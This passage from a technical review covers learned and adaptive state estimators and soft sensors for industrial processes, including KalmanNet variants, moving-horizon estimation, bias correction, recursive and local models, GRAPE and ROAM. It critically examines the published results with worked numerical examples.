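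| Noise variances Q and R | A noisier sensor, a less steady process | If the sensor's noise rises from 1 to 5 and the gain stays at 0.5, the typical error is 2.9, while the best gain would give 1.8 |
| Gain | Any of these, or innovations unlike those in training | A gain that stays below 0 or above 2 makes the error grow at every step |

The best-known filter with a learned gain is KalmanNet, which Revach and colleagues introduced in 2022. Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues explain its structure in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026). KalmanNet keeps the engineer's models of the process and the sensor, but a recurrent neural network computes the gain K. The network receives the innovation, the difference between the last two readings, and two recent changes in the estimate. Its three recurrent units replace Q, P⁻ and S. Training minimises the squared error of the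 corrected estimate, so it needs records of the true state. The engineer doesn't need to know the noise variances, but the original KalmanNet doesn't output P.

Later variants learn other parts of the filter. Split-KalmanNet uses separate networks for the uncertainty of the prediction and of the innovation. Blind-KalmanNet, from *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026), learns the process model as well as the gain and needs only the sensor model in advance. This suits a process that nobody can describe in equations, but it replaces equations such as a mass balance, which still holds at loads outside the training records, with a learned model that may not hold there.

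### A learned gain that copied the radar

A filter can learn its gain from data with outliers and still not resist them. In *Unscented KalmanNet*, Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026) simulated a radar tracking a turning target and added large errors to 10% of the readings. They trained the learned filters on 2,400 such runs and tested them on 300 more. The table gives the typical position error in metres.

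| Method | Ordinary readings | False readings | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar reading alone | 52 | 355 | 122 |
| Unscented Kalman filter | 90 | 115 | 92 |
| KalmanNet | 53 | 355 | 123 |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 74 | 93 | 76 |

KalmanNet's errors almost match those of the raw radar. It had learned to move its estimate nearly all the way to each new reading, which works well unless the reading is false. Distribution shift can't explain these errors, because the training data contained the same false readings. Both unscented filters had lower overall errors, so a better gain existed and training didn't find it. The comparison may be partly unfair to KalmanNet, because a filter no more accurate than its sensor may be badly trained.

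Results on real road data are also mixed. According to Mehrfard and colleagues, an earlier evaluation on automotive radar found the original KalmanNet unstable and less accurate than rule-based filters. Their own version, AM-KNet, has separate network modules for radar, lidar and camera. Tested on the nuScenes driving data with lidar and camera only, it had an average error along one axis of 2.13 metres, against 4.35 for an unscented Kalman filter. The median error was 0.26 metres for both, so AM-KNet's advantage came from fewer or smaller large errors, not from better tracking in ordinary moments. The researchers hadn't tuned the comparison filters intensively, and tuning can greatly affect how a Kalman filter handles bad data.

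### Adapting to changes without reference values

Plant operators rarely know the true state, so recent designs adapt a learned filter using its innovations. In the scalar example, the gain that minimises the average squared innovation also minimises the estimation error, provided the sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next.

However, the innovation is a weak signal for learning the gain. If the standard deviation of the sensor's noise rises from 1 to 5, changing the gain from 0.5 to its best value of 0.13 reduces the average squared estimation error from 8.5 to 3.3, but the average squared innovation only from 34 to 29. Most of the innovation is sensor noise that no gain can remove, so the filter needs many readings to detect the improvement.

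CASA-KalmanNet tries to adapt only when necessary. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*. A second network reads the size of the last few innovations and produces a score p between 0 and 1 for how unreliable KalmanNet has become. The score sets the learning rate:

learning rate = ε·max(p − threshold, 0),

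where ε sets the scale of the updates. Below the threshold, the filter stays as it is. Above it, one training step per reading adjusts KalmanNet to reduce the squared innovation, with a penalty on large network weights.

In the test closest to real use, Zhang and colleagues added artificial noise to the positions in a ground robot's recorded path and raised the noise variance 500-fold halfway through each run. The table shows their results converted from decibels.

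| Filter | Mean squared error | Updates during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with the old noise setting | 0.38 | 0 |
| KalmanNet, frozen | 8.2 | 0 |
| KalmanNet, updated at every step | 0.77 | 22,200 |
| CASA-KalmanNet | 0.09 | 10,705 |

The frozen KalmanNet had about 21 times the squared error of an ordinary Kalman filter with the wrong noise setting, so learning the gain made this change far more harmful. KalmanNet also did worse than the ordinary filter when it was updated at every step. Updating it selectively gave by far the best result, but the comparison omits an obvious competitor, a classical filter that estimates the new noise variance from its own innovations.

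A Kalman filter given the correct new values was still much more accurate than CASA-KalmanNet. In simulated one-dimensional motion with a sudden rise in sensor noise, the Kalman filter's squared position error was about an eighth as large at the middle noise level. When the process model changed, its error was about a thirtieth as large. The researchers expect large structural changes to need a new process model, because the innovations depend on the old one.

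CASA-KalmanNet needs true states from the new conditions only to train its change detector. The researchers trained the detector on labelled runs with the same type of change as in the test, but at different times. Each run had a single change. The results therefore don't show how the detector would respond to an unfamiliar type of fault, and the researchers warn that it may miss drift that is much slower than its window of innovations.

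OTAKNet, from He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Adaptive Kalman Filtering via Optimal Transport*, adapts at every step but compares whole distributions instead of single innovations. It draws a set of readings that the filter considers likely, and builds a second set by adding each of the last 20 innovations to the current reading. It then calculates the cost of moving one set onto the other, where moving a point costs the square of the distance. For two normal distributions of a single reading, the minimum cost is

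(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the means and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations. A filter that expects a spread of 1.4 when its innovations have a spread of 5.8 therefore incurs a large cost, and training steps reduce it by changing the filter's noise estimates.

He and colleagues tested OTAKNet mainly on the Lorenz system, three chaotic equations that researchers often use to test filters. They trained at one level of sensor noise and tested at five, holding it constant during each run. OTAKNet's squared error was 24% to 55% lower than KalmanNet's. The 24% reduction was at the noise level used in training, so part of the improvement probably isn't a response to changed noise. Their proof also assumes that the innovations keep the same statistics, so it covers noise that has changed and settled but not noise that keeps drifting.

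On real satellite positioning data from the same robot, OTAKNet's squared error was only about 6% lower than KalmanNet's, a difference well within the variation across the four test stretches. With less training data, its error was about 41% lower. In a simulated test, OTAKNet took 21 seconds, while an extended Kalman filter took half a second. The slower speed would matter on a drone but hardly in a plant that reads its sensors once a minute.

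When a sensor is faulty, adaptation can make the estimate follow it more closely in both designs. Suppose the sensor's bias begins to wander, adding a variance of 4.5 to each step. The readings then look like those of a process with Q = 5, and the gain that minimises the innovations rises from 0.5 to 0.85. In cause B, the new feed, the innovations stay normal, so neither filter would adapt.

### Whether the reported uncertainty matches the errors

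A filter that reports P lets operators judge how far to trust an estimate, but only if P matches the actual errors. Researchers check this with the normalised estimation error squared,

eᵀP⁻¹e,

where e is the error of the whole state and P⁻¹ is the inverse of the reported covariance matrix. For a correct filter with normally distributed errors, the average equals the number of states. A higher value means that the filter is overconfident.

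Recursive KalmanNet learns both the gain and part of the covariance. In *Recursive KalmanNet*, Falcon, Mortada and colleagues (2025) tested it on simulated motion along a line, where the correct value is 2. The sensor's noise rose fivefold at step 75. They trained one version on runs with this change and two others on runs with constant noise, either low or high.

| Filter | Value at step 70 | Value at step 80 | Squared error at step 80, relative to the best filter |
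|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with correct noise | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Kalman filter with noise variance fixed at 1 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Trained on the change | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Trained on constant noise, similar levels | 1.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Trained on constant noise, distant levels | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Just after the change, the two versions trained without it were overconfident and slightly less accurate than the Kalman filter with the wrong noise setting. Falcon and colleagues conclude that accuracy generalises well and only the covariance degrades. That conclusion fits their plots of the gain, which settles near the ideal value, but it doesn't fit the results for the first few readings after the change.

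Unscented KalmanNet keeps the unscented filter's calculation of P and limits what the networks can alter. One network scales the noise variances to between a tenth and 50 times their preset values. A second adds a bounded correction to the gain. Training penalises both the errors and any mismatch between them and P.

Ko and Shafieezadeh tested the filter on 11 real drone flights, training on ten and testing on the one left out. Its 95% regions contained the true state 91% of the time, compared with 54% for Bayesian KalmanNet, which estimates its uncertainty from random variations of the network, and 3% for the ordinary unscented filter. Its average position error was 0.43 metres, compared with 0.55 metres for the unscented filter.

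The 3% mainly shows that the unscented filter's preset noise values were much too small. An engineer would normally increase them after seeing such results, and that alone might have closed much of the gap in coverage. In the paper's three simulated systems, the training runs contained the same model errors as the test runs, so these tests show that the learned filter can compensate for a wrong process model, but not that its uncertainty stays correct after an unfamiliar change. The flights left out of training are better evidence, although they came from the same indoor setting.

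Plant operators can check a filter's innovations without knowing the true state, which they would need to calculate the normalised estimation error. For a single sensor, v²/S, the squared innovation divided by its predicted variance, should average 1. Over 100 readings, a correct filter's average lies between 0.67 and 1.40 about 99% of the time. If the sensor's noise rises from 1 to 5 and the filter doesn't adapt, the average is 17. An unmodelled trend of 1 per step gives an average of 3. The average innovation helps to distinguish these cases because it stays near zero when only the noise has grown but moves to 2 with the trend. Conformal intervals are an alternative for filters that don't report P.

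### Sliding-mode observers and moving-horizon estimation

An observer, like a filter, combines a process model with a correction from the readings, but its designer usually aims for guaranteed convergence instead of the smallest average error. In a learned observer, a neural network ĝ predicts how fast the state changes. A sliding-mode correction then pushes the estimate towards the reading at a fixed rate L, whatever the size of the difference:

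dŷ/dt = ĝ(ŷ) + L·sign(x − ŷ).

If the network's predicted rate is never wrong by more than D, and the correction rate L is greater than D, the gap between estimate and reading shrinks by at least L − D per unit of time. With D = 1 and L = 3, a gap of 10 closes within five time units. The correction also limits the effect of outliers. A false reading that lasts 0.1 time units can shift the estimate by only about 0.6, because at most it changes the correction from 3 in one direction to 3 in the other.

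The guarantee depends on D, which engineers can estimate only for conditions like those in the training records. If a new feed makes the network's error larger than L, the estimate can move away from the readings without limit. Raising L guards against this but makes outliers more harmful. Random noise constantly flips the sign, so the estimate jitters. Designers usually replace the jump in the sign function with a steep slope, which reduces the jitter but leaves a small error. Because the estimate converges to the reading, any bias in the reading carries over to the estimate.

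Moving-horizon estimation reconsiders the last N steps each time a reading arrives. It chooses the whole sequence of states that minimises

(y(t−N) − ȳ)²/P̄ + Σ (y(k) − g(y(k−1)))²/Q + Σ (x(k) − h(y(k)))²/R.

The first term summarises everything before the window as an estimate ȳ with variance P̄. The second penalises changes that the process model g doesn't predict, and the third penalises differences between the actual readings and those the sensor model h predicts. With linear models and a correct first term, the estimate of the latest state equals the Kalman filter's. The engineer can learn g or h from data and add limits, such as keeping a composition between 0 and 1.

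The window helps with outliers because later readings can change how the estimator treats an earlier one. Suppose the engineer replaces the squares in both sums with Huber losses, again with a threshold of 1.345 standard deviations. In the random-walk example, a single reading of 10 after a long run of zeros moves the estimate by only 1.3. If the next reading is also 10, one jump in the process gives a smaller total loss than two false readings, and the estimate moves to 9.2. The estimator therefore follows a real jump after two readings, faster than the ordinary Kalman filter. But two false readings in a row would leave it 9.2 too high, worse than any filter in the earlier table. Robustness still conflicts with fast response, although it now takes two false readings to cause a large error.

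The method is also attractive for plants because a late laboratory result can enter the calculation at the time its sample was taken, if the window reaches back that far. However, each estimate requires an optimisation, which may stop at a suboptimal solution when the process model is a neural network.

### Tests on real equipment

None of the six papers on learned filters reports a test on a reactor, a tank or any other process equipment.

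| Filter | Simulated tests | Tests with real data |
|---|---|---|
| CASA-KalmanNet | Linear motion, Lorenz system | Robot path with artificial readings |
| OTAKNet | Lorenz system | Robot with satellite positioning |
| Recursive KalmanNet | Motion along a line | None |
| Unscented KalmanNet | Lorenz system, nonlinear oscillator, radar | 11 drone flights |
| AM-KNet | None | Two sets of road data |
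| Blind-KalmanNet | Linear and nonlinear systems | Drone positions |

These filters suit moving objects better than plants. The laws of motion stay the same, while a plant's behaviour can change with its feedstock. A precise reference system can also record an object's true position many times a second. The simulated radar test used 2,400 training runs of 120 steps, or 288,000 known states. A plant with one laboratory value a day would need almost 800 years to collect as many, and about seven years to match the 2,600 training steps from the robot with satellite positioning.

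A plant would therefore have to train such a filter on a simulator, or mostly on innovations, and then check it against its few laboratory values. The simulated penicillin process described earlier would be a reasonable first test. The comparison should include a well-tuned Kalman filter with a gate and a static soft sensor, which uses no past readings and so recovers as soon as its sensors do.

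## Updating the estimator when the process has changed

Once engineers have ruled out the sensors and the analyser and traced an error to the process, they have to change the estimator. It makes sense to try the smallest changes first, because they need the fewest reference measurements and are the easiest to undo.

| Option | What changes | Reference values needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
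| Bias correction | One number added to the estimate | A few | Wrong at other loads if the slope has changed |
| Recursive update | All the weights, a little at a time | A steady supply | Learns from bad samples and forgets rare regimes |
| Local model | The records behind each estimate | An archive that covers the regimes | Mixes old and new relations after a hidden shift |
| Domain adaptation | The inputs or a network's internal features | Few or none from the new mode | Removes real changes in quality |
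| Retraining | The whole model | Dozens to hundreds from the new conditions | Too few new records or too many outdated ones |

### Correcting the bias

A bias correction adds a number b to the estimate and adjusts it whenever a laboratory value y arrives:

b ← (1 − α)·b + α·(y − ŷ).

Here ŷ is the uncorrected estimate for the moment of the sample, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the correction b adapts. In cause B, the new feed, ŷ is 0.5 too high, so b should settle at −0.5. After n samples, a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of the bias remains. A larger α removes the bias sooner but passes more laboratory error into the estimate. With the random error of 0.30 used earlier for these differences, b has a random error of 0.30·√(α/(2 − α)).

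| α | Samples until the bias is below 0.1 | Typical error while the process is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | Never | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 |

A bias correction can also prevent the monitor from detecting the change. If engineers apply the earlier CUSUM to the corrected estimates, with α at 0.2, the sum peaks at 0.48 in cause B, below its limit of 0.90. They should instead chart the uncorrected differences or set an alarm on the size of b.

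The correction follows any lasting difference, whatever the cause. If the analyser reads 0.3 too high, the estimate soon becomes 0.3 too high as well. With the biased thermometer (cause A), the correction settles at −0.5. When technicians replace the thermometer, the estimate is 0.5 too low and takes another eight samples to recover at α = 0.2.

A change of slope causes a different error. Suppose the true relation changes from y = x to y = 0.8x while the process runs at x = 2. The model gives 2 instead of 1.6, so the correction b settles at −0.4. If the load then falls and x becomes −1, the corrected estimate is −1.4 and the true value is −0.8. The error is 0.6, three times the 0.2 it would be without the correction.

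### Updating the weights recursively

Recursive least squares adjusts every weight after each laboratory value. For readings x, with a constant 1 added for the offset, and weights w, the steps are

gain: K = P·x/(λ + xᵀP·x)
weights: w ← w + K·(y − wᵀx)
uncertainty: P ← (P − K·xᵀP)/λ

The matrix P tracks how uncertain the weights are. The forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1, reduces the influence of old samples. With λ = 0.95 and one sample a day, a sample from 60 days ago counts about 5% as much as today's, so data from a feed last used two months ago will have little influence on the model. Recursive PLS applies the same idea to partial least squares.

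Updating more parameters adds more random error to the estimate. In the column example with λ = 0.95, updating only an offset adds a random error of about 0.05, while updating nine input weights and an offset adds about 0.15.

Kano and Ogawa describe three weaknesses of recursive methods. An abnormal sample can spoil the model, the model adapts too slowly to an abrupt change, and a long period in a narrow operating range fits the model so closely to that range that it fails elsewhere. The third weakness can become severe because steady inputs carry little information about the weights, while dividing by λ keeps increasing P. At λ = 0.95, P can grow about a hundredfold in 90 samples. The next unusual sample or faulty reading may then change the weights drastically. Engineers can prevent this by pausing the update while the inputs are steady.

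Engineers can keep out bad samples by skipping the update whenever the squared prediction error (SPE) is above its limit. Kano and Ogawa mention a similar combination of estimation and monitoring, which uses independent component analysis to detect abnormal situations, and call such combinations effective to a certain extent. But a new operating regime also raises SPE, so the same rule discards the samples most needed to update the model.

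### Building a local model from similar records

Just-in-time modelling has no permanent regression. When the plant needs an estimate for the current readings x_q, the software fits a small model to similar past records, uses it once and discards it. A common version chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − x_q‖²/h²)·(yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ)²,

where h sets how quickly a record's influence falls with distance. Each new laboratory value joins the archive. If engineers later discover that a record was wrong, they can delete it and its effect disappears, whereas a recursive model has already absorbed it. The method was rare in the 2009 Japanese survey, with 10 of the 439 soft sensors.

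Selecting records by distance alone can pick the wrong ones. Suppose two readings are always equal in one operating regime and always opposite in another. The current readings are (0.2, 0.2), which fits the first regime. A record of (0.1, −0.1) from the second regime is much closer to them than a record of (1, 1) from the first. Correlation-based just-in-time modelling, which Fujiwara and colleagues proposed in 2009, avoids this by also comparing how the readings relate to one another, using the SPE of the current readings under a PCA model of the candidate records. In the example, SPE is 0 for the first regime and 0.08 for the second, so the method favours records from the first.

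Kano and Ogawa compare recursive PLS with local models built by the correlation-based method on the gasoline column at the Oita ethylene plant. The archive initially held data from April 2006 to February 2007, and both methods estimated the aromatics content for the next 300 days. The root mean squared error was 1.33 for recursive PLS and 0.90 for the local models, and the correlation with the laboratory values was 0.67 and 0.83, respectively. They describe the improvement as about 28%, but the printed errors correspond to a 32% reduction.

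Much of the difference came after day 100, when the compressor's pressure changed and the recursive model developed a lasting bias. The bias survived many daily updates, which suggests that the recursive model was still giving old data a lot of weight. A shorter memory might have narrowed the gap, as might a simple bias correction, which the reported comparison doesn't include. Kano also helped to develop the correlation-based method. The result is good evidence that local models can work for most of a year on a real column, but weaker evidence that they beat a well-tuned alternative.

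Local models have trouble with hidden shifts, because the new readings resemble old records in which y had a different value. Suppose the archive holds 300 daily records from before the new feed in cause B. After 30 days on the new feed, only 30 of the 330 records contain the new relation. A method that selects records by their readings alone will draw about 9% of its selection from the new period, so the bias falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. Engineers can reduce the bias faster by favouring recent records, but the method then starts to forget rare regimes, as a recursive model does.

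### Adapting to a new operating mode

Domain adaptation carries a model from one set of conditions, where the plant has many reference values, to another where it has few or none. In the usual approach, a neural network converts the readings into internal features φ(x), and training makes the features from the two modes look alike:

minimise Σ (y − wᵀφ(x))² + c·MMD²(φ(x_old), φ(x_new)).

The first term uses only the old laboratory values. The second is the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier, weighted by c. The update therefore needs readings from the new mode but no laboratory values from it.

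The simplest form shifts and rescales each sensor's readings so that their average and spread match those in the old mode. In cause A, thermometer 1 reads 1.5 too high on average, so matching the averages subtracts 1.5 and makes the estimate correct. If instead the sensors are healthy and the new mode produces a composition 0.5 higher, all three averages rise by 0.5, the method subtracts 0.5 from each, and the estimate is 0.5 too low. Engineers can't tell from the readings alone whether the sensors or the product changed, so matching distributions is safe only if they already know which. In cause B, the readings have the same distribution as before, so the method does nothing.

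A few laboratory values from the new mode make the adaptation much safer. Engineers can use them to fine-tune the network, often changing only its last layer to keep the features learned from the old mode. Meta-learning prepares the network for this fine-tuning by training it on many small adaptation tasks. Zong and colleagues point out that all these methods normally change the model's parameters, so they can't be used on a frozen model without a new approval.

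### When to retrain

Retraining refits all the parameters by minimising Σ (y − f(x))² over a selected set of records. The smaller the change, the more new records it needs to improve on the old model. Suppose a linear model has ten weights and the usual random error of 0.30. If the old model's estimates are 0.5 too high, a new model trained only on data from after the change becomes more accurate after about 15 laboratory values. If they are only 0.1 too high, that takes about 100 values, or more than three months of daily samples. A neural network generally needs many more.

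If the estimator is trained on the old and new records together, the old relation outweighs the new one, as it does in a local model. Training on the new records alone leaves out the regimes that haven't occurred since the change. One compromise is to keep all the records and add an input that specifies the feed. The old records then still determine the slopes, and the new ones are needed only to determine the offset.

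A plant can retrain the model on a schedule or wait for a trigger. Cao and colleagues suggest triggering an update with a statistical test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov. A test on the readings responds to every planned change of load, even if the model handles it well, and misses cause B. An alarm from the laboratory differences is better evidence that the model needs attention, if technicians have checked the analyser first.

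Even then, a bias correction may be enough. If the remaining errors rise and fall with the load or with a particular input, the slope has changed and the model needs retraining. Updating the model automatically after every sample isn't necessarily better. The learned filter in the earlier robot test was far more accurate when it adapted only after detecting a change.

### GRAPE: a fixed model with two correctors

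In GRAPE, a virtual metrology method for wafers, Choi and colleagues combine a fixed model with two small updates. The fixed model is a ridge regression on summary features of the equipment signals, such as averages, peak times and dominant frequencies. The final estimate adds two corrections to this model's output.

The first corrector is a small linear model that uses the features most strongly correlated with the fixed model's errors on the training data. Its weights w start at zero and change after each wafer:

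w ← w + η·e·z/(‖z‖² + c),

where z holds the selected features, e is the latest error and c is a small constant. Leaving out c, an update with η = 0.1 would remove a tenth of the error if the same wafer came again.

The second corrector is a bias correction that keeps a running average of recent errors at each of four levels: all wafers, each piece of equipment, each chamber, and each combination of equipment and chamber. Levels with more wafers get more weight, in proportion to n/(n + m), where n is the number of wafers and m is a constant. With m = 20, a chamber with five wafers would get a weight of 0.2 and one with 180 wafers a weight of 0.9, before rescaling. An extra term for extreme shifts adds half of each new error to the correction.

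The researchers tested GRAPE on two sets of etching data, probably from Samsung, which funded the study. The sets cover 899 and 5,798 wafers, and the target is a dimension of the etched pattern, measured with light. The researchers kept the last 60% of each set for testing and did not use it to choose models or settings. The table gives the root mean squared errors.

| Method | First data set | Second data set |
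|---|---|---|
| Fixed ridge regression | 1.297 | 1.138 |
| Online linear regression | 0.988 | 0.810 |
| AdaOTP (adaptive mix of predictors) | 0.231 | 0.815 |
| GRAPE without the second corrector | 1.233 | 1.131 |
| GRAPE | 0.210 | 0.796 |

Choi and colleagues report that GRAPE was 6.1% better than the best rivals on the first set and 10.1% better on the second, averaging the relative gains in root mean squared error, mean absolute error and R². Recalculating from the printed results gives the same 6.1% for the first set but 11.9% for the second. The average is also misleading for the second set, because a small rise in R², from 0.16 to 0.21, counts as a 30% gain. The root mean squared error fell by only 1.7%, to 89% of the error from always guessing the average value.

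The gain over a fixed model is much larger, especially on the first data set, where the target jumped to a new level. Nearly all of this gain depends on the second corrector, without which GRAPE's error was only 5% lower than the fixed regression's on the first set and 1% lower on the second. The study doesn't test the second corrector alone or compare GRAPE with a plain bias correction, so it doesn't show how much of the added complexity is useful.

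The results also depend heavily on implementation details. On the first dataset, replacing the first corrector's update rule with recursive least squares raised the error from 0.21 to 0.77, even though that corrector achieved little by itself. Choi and colleagues chose the settings on an earlier part of the data, and a factory couldn't be sure that its own settings would still work after the next jump.

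GRAPE's tests had no laboratory delay. In a factory, late results would leave more wafers uncorrected after a jump and could destabilise the term for extreme shifts. Suppose a correction adds half of each observed error, but each result arrives three wafers late. The correction would keep responding to errors it had already removed. After a jump of 1, the error would swing to −1.25, then to 1.5, and the swings would keep growing. GRAPE activates this term only for large shifts, which might limit the swings. The simple rule for b given earlier doesn't have this problem, because it averages the errors of the uncorrected model.

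### ROAM: correcting a frozen model with logs and late labels

A frozen model must be corrected without changing its parameters. ROAM, the method from Zong and colleagues, describes the mismatch between model and process with a vector z of five numbers. They represent a sensor offset, a sensor scaling error, a hidden change in load, a change in how quickly the process responds, and a change in the relation between the model's internal state and the target.

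When a new operating period begins, a large language model reads the operating logs, the maintenance records and some first diagnostics. For each of the five numbers it gives a direction d between −1 and 1, a strength s and a confidence c between 0 and 1. It also gives one overall uncertainty u. ROAM turns these into a starting guess:

mean = d·s
variance = v_min + (v_max − v_min)·((1 − c) + u)/2.

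Suppose a log entry suggests that a pressure sensor reads too high, and the language model outputs d = 1, s = 0.6, c = 0.8 and u = 0.2. The starting guess for the offset is then 0.6, and its variance is one fifth of the way from the smallest allowed value to the largest.

ROAM then updates z much as a Kalman filter updates its state. When a late reference value arrives, the frozen model's error e should equal bᵀz, where the vector b depends on the model's internal state. With μ for the current mean of z and Σ for its covariance,

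gain: K = Σ·b/(bᵀΣ·b + σ²)
update: μ ← μ + K·(e − bᵀμ),

where σ² is the noise variance of the reference values. Sensor diagnostics update only the first two numbers, and process diagnostics only the other three.

The correction added to the estimate is bᵀμ, reduced by several safety factors. One factor compares the size of μ with its uncertainty and halves the correction when the two are equal. A risk gate shrinks the correction further when the uncertainty is large or when μ is far from anything seen in training. A trust gate can reduce the sensor-related part by up to half if the readings look abnormal. If the evidence is too weak, the output returns to the frozen model's estimate.

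ROAM reduced the error under hidden shift by about 20% for all seven thickener models, to between 18.2 and 19.7. This is still hundreds of times the usual error of the better models. Under sensor faults, five models improved and two got worse, including the transformer, whose mean absolute error rose from 2.50 to 2.67. In the faulty penicillin batches, ROAM lowered every model's error by 7% to 25%.

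### What the ablation shows

An ablation removes parts of a method to find out what each contributes. Zong and colleagues did this for the GRU, one of the recurrent networks in the thickener test. The table gives mean absolute errors in the same units as before.

| Version | Visible shift | Hidden shift | Sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.672 | 22.957 | 2.341 |
| Late reference values only | 0.661 | 20.461 | 2.197 |
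| Reference values and diagnostics, no language model | 0.556 | 18.468 | 1.862 |
| Full ROAM | 0.551 | 18.329 | 1.752 |
| Full ROAM without the trust gate | 0.552 | 18.344 | 1.841 |
| Full ROAM without either gate | 0.731 | 5.306 | 1.725 |

Late reference values account for just over half of the improvement under hidden shift, and together with the diagnostics they account for 97%. The language model supplies the remaining 3%, but its share is 19% for sensor faults. The ablation suggests that the reference values and diagnostics explain most of ROAM's advantage over other kinds of adaptation, although Zong and colleagues credit written evidence. Replacing the language model with another changed the errors by at most 5%.

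This test may understate the value of the logs in a plant. The researchers explain that the starting guess soon stops mattering because later observations replace it. The thickener data contain a concentration for every minute, so reference values probably arrived often. A plant with one laboratory value a day could wait a day for the first correction, and until then a log entry about a new feed might be its only evidence. An ablation with daily reference values would show whether the language model helps during that wait.

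The gates have a much larger effect. Removing both reduces the error under hidden shift from 18.3 to 5.3. The error rises only under visible shift, to 0.73, slightly above the frozen model's 0.67. The average error over the test's seven hidden shifts, two visible shifts and three sensor faults is 11.2 with the gates and 3.6 without them. The risk gate causes almost all of this difference. Removing the trust gate alone makes the results slightly worse in Zong and colleagues' figures, although they write that it helps slightly.

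The risk gate probably does so much harm because it shrinks corrections that lie far from the training examples, and a large shift needs a correction of that kind. The gate may still be worth having in a plant where a wrong log entry or a faulty analyser could cause a large false correction. The ablation contains no such case, so it measures the gate's harm without testing its main benefit. An engineer could set the gate by feeding ROAM false reference values and misleading log entries, then comparing the error they cause with the 13 units of error that the gate leaves uncorrected.

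ROAM also did better under hidden shift than three methods that change the network's parameters:

| Method | Visible shift | Hidden shift | Sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.549 | 22.566 | 1.983 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.475 | 22.903 | 2.289 |
| MAML (meta-learning) | 0.510 | 21.447 | 1.960 |
| ROAM | 0.551 | 18.329 | 1.752 |

Fine-tuning the last layer reduced the error under hidden shift by less than 2%. This is surprising because that layer normally includes an offset, so with frequent reference values it should have been able to remove a lasting bias. The fine-tuning may have used too few values or too small a step. A plain bias correction would be a better comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

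ROAM changes the estimator's output even though the parameters are frozen, so the estimate is no longer the one the plant approved. A careful plant would approve the correction as well, perhaps with a limit on its size. ROAM also needs usable written records and assumes that the main operating condition seldom changes within one period. The researchers found it less effective when several causes of error changed sharply at once.

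### Choosing causal inputs to avoid updates

Engineers can also try to prevent some of these errors by choosing inputs whose relation to the target is less likely to change. Suppose a feed property x₁ affects the quality y, so that y equals x₁ plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. A controller then sets a flow x₂ that follows y to within 0.1. A regression will rely mainly on x₂ because it predicts y more accurately. If engineers retune the controller so that x₂ is only half of y, the estimate falls to about half the true value. A model that uses only x₁ has a typical error of 0.5 both before and after the change, but before the change that error is about five times larger than the regression's.

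Chen, Li and Zio (2026), in *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling*, choose inputs by cross mapping. If a temperature influences quality, past quality values should contain traces of it. The method finds earlier moments when quality had followed a similar recent pattern, and uses the temperatures at those moments to predict the present temperature. The causal strength is the correlation between predicted and actual temperatures, which they calculate for time delays of up to 100 samples. A second version also removes influence that passes through other variables. They keep inputs whose causal strength exceeds a threshold, which they set to minimize error on validation data.

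The method assumes that validation error shows which inputs are suitable, and that readings more recent than the identified delay don't matter. A check in the paper casts doubt on both assumptions. Adding three of these newer readings per variable reduced the test error. Adding still more increased the test error while the validation error kept falling, so validation error couldn't be used to choose how many to add.

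A more basic difficulty is that many useful inputs are effects of the quality rather than causes of it. In the column example, composition determines the boiling temperature, so selecting only causes would discard all three thermometers. In the debutanizer data, Chen and colleagues find that the two temperatures at the bottom of the column have only weak causal strength, and they explain that the butane content influences them. Their method still selected some past values of both.

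Variables under tight control cause the opposite problem. According to process knowledge, the debutanizer's top pressure should strongly affect the butane content, but the method didn't detect this because the pressure hardly varied. It missed the feed flow of a stirred-tank reactor for the same reason. A model without these inputs works while control stays tight but can fail when a controller changes.

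On data without a deliberate shift, choosing inputs by the first version of cross mapping improved accuracy. Compared with PLS using all past readings, it reduced the root mean squared error on scaled data from 0.122 to 0.099 for the debutanizer and from 0.141 to 0.077 for the reactor. Choosing inputs by simple correlation gave 0.106 for the debutanizer, so much of the gain there came from having fewer inputs, whether or not they were causal.

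The evidence for stability is weaker. Chen and colleagues moved the boundary between training and validation data and measured how much the test error varied. On the debutanizer, the standard deviation of the error was 0.0007 for the second version of cross mapping, 0.0013 for all inputs and 0.0047 for the first version. They tested every model on the same period, which for the debutanizer lasted about two and a half days if the samples are six minutes apart. The experiment therefore measures sensitivity to the choice of training data and provides little evidence about what happens after the feed changes or a controller is retuned.

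Cao and colleagues, who also recommend causal methods, propose the standard deviation of a model's error across operating conditions, which is a more useful measure for a plant. This spread can be large even when replacing one training record hardly changes the model, although they claim otherwise. For example, a model that always outputs zero doesn't depend on its training records at all, yet its error grows in any regime where the true value moves away from zero. Engineers therefore have to measure the spread directly, by holding out one regime at a time. In the same test, they should apply a bias correction to the model that uses all inputs, because correcting it with a few laboratory values may help as much as choosing causal inputs carefully.

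## Camera-based estimators under dirt, changed lighting and unfamiliar scenes

Engineers use cameras when a process's appearance reveals something that ordinary instruments don't measure. The model receives a million pixels instead of readings from a few dozen sensors, but all the pixels depend on one lens, one mounting and often one lamp.

### Froth and flame

Flotation plants separate minerals from waste rock by blowing air through a slurry of ground ore. Mineral particles stick to the bubbles and rise into a froth, which the plant collects as concentrate. *Cross-Modal Interaction Fusion-Based Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Method for Industrial Froth Flotation Concentrate Grade* (2025) reports a delay of one to two hours for laboratory measurements of grade. In the tungsten plant it describes, high-grade froth is compact and shiny with small, even bubbles, while low-grade froth is watery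 with large, irregular ones.

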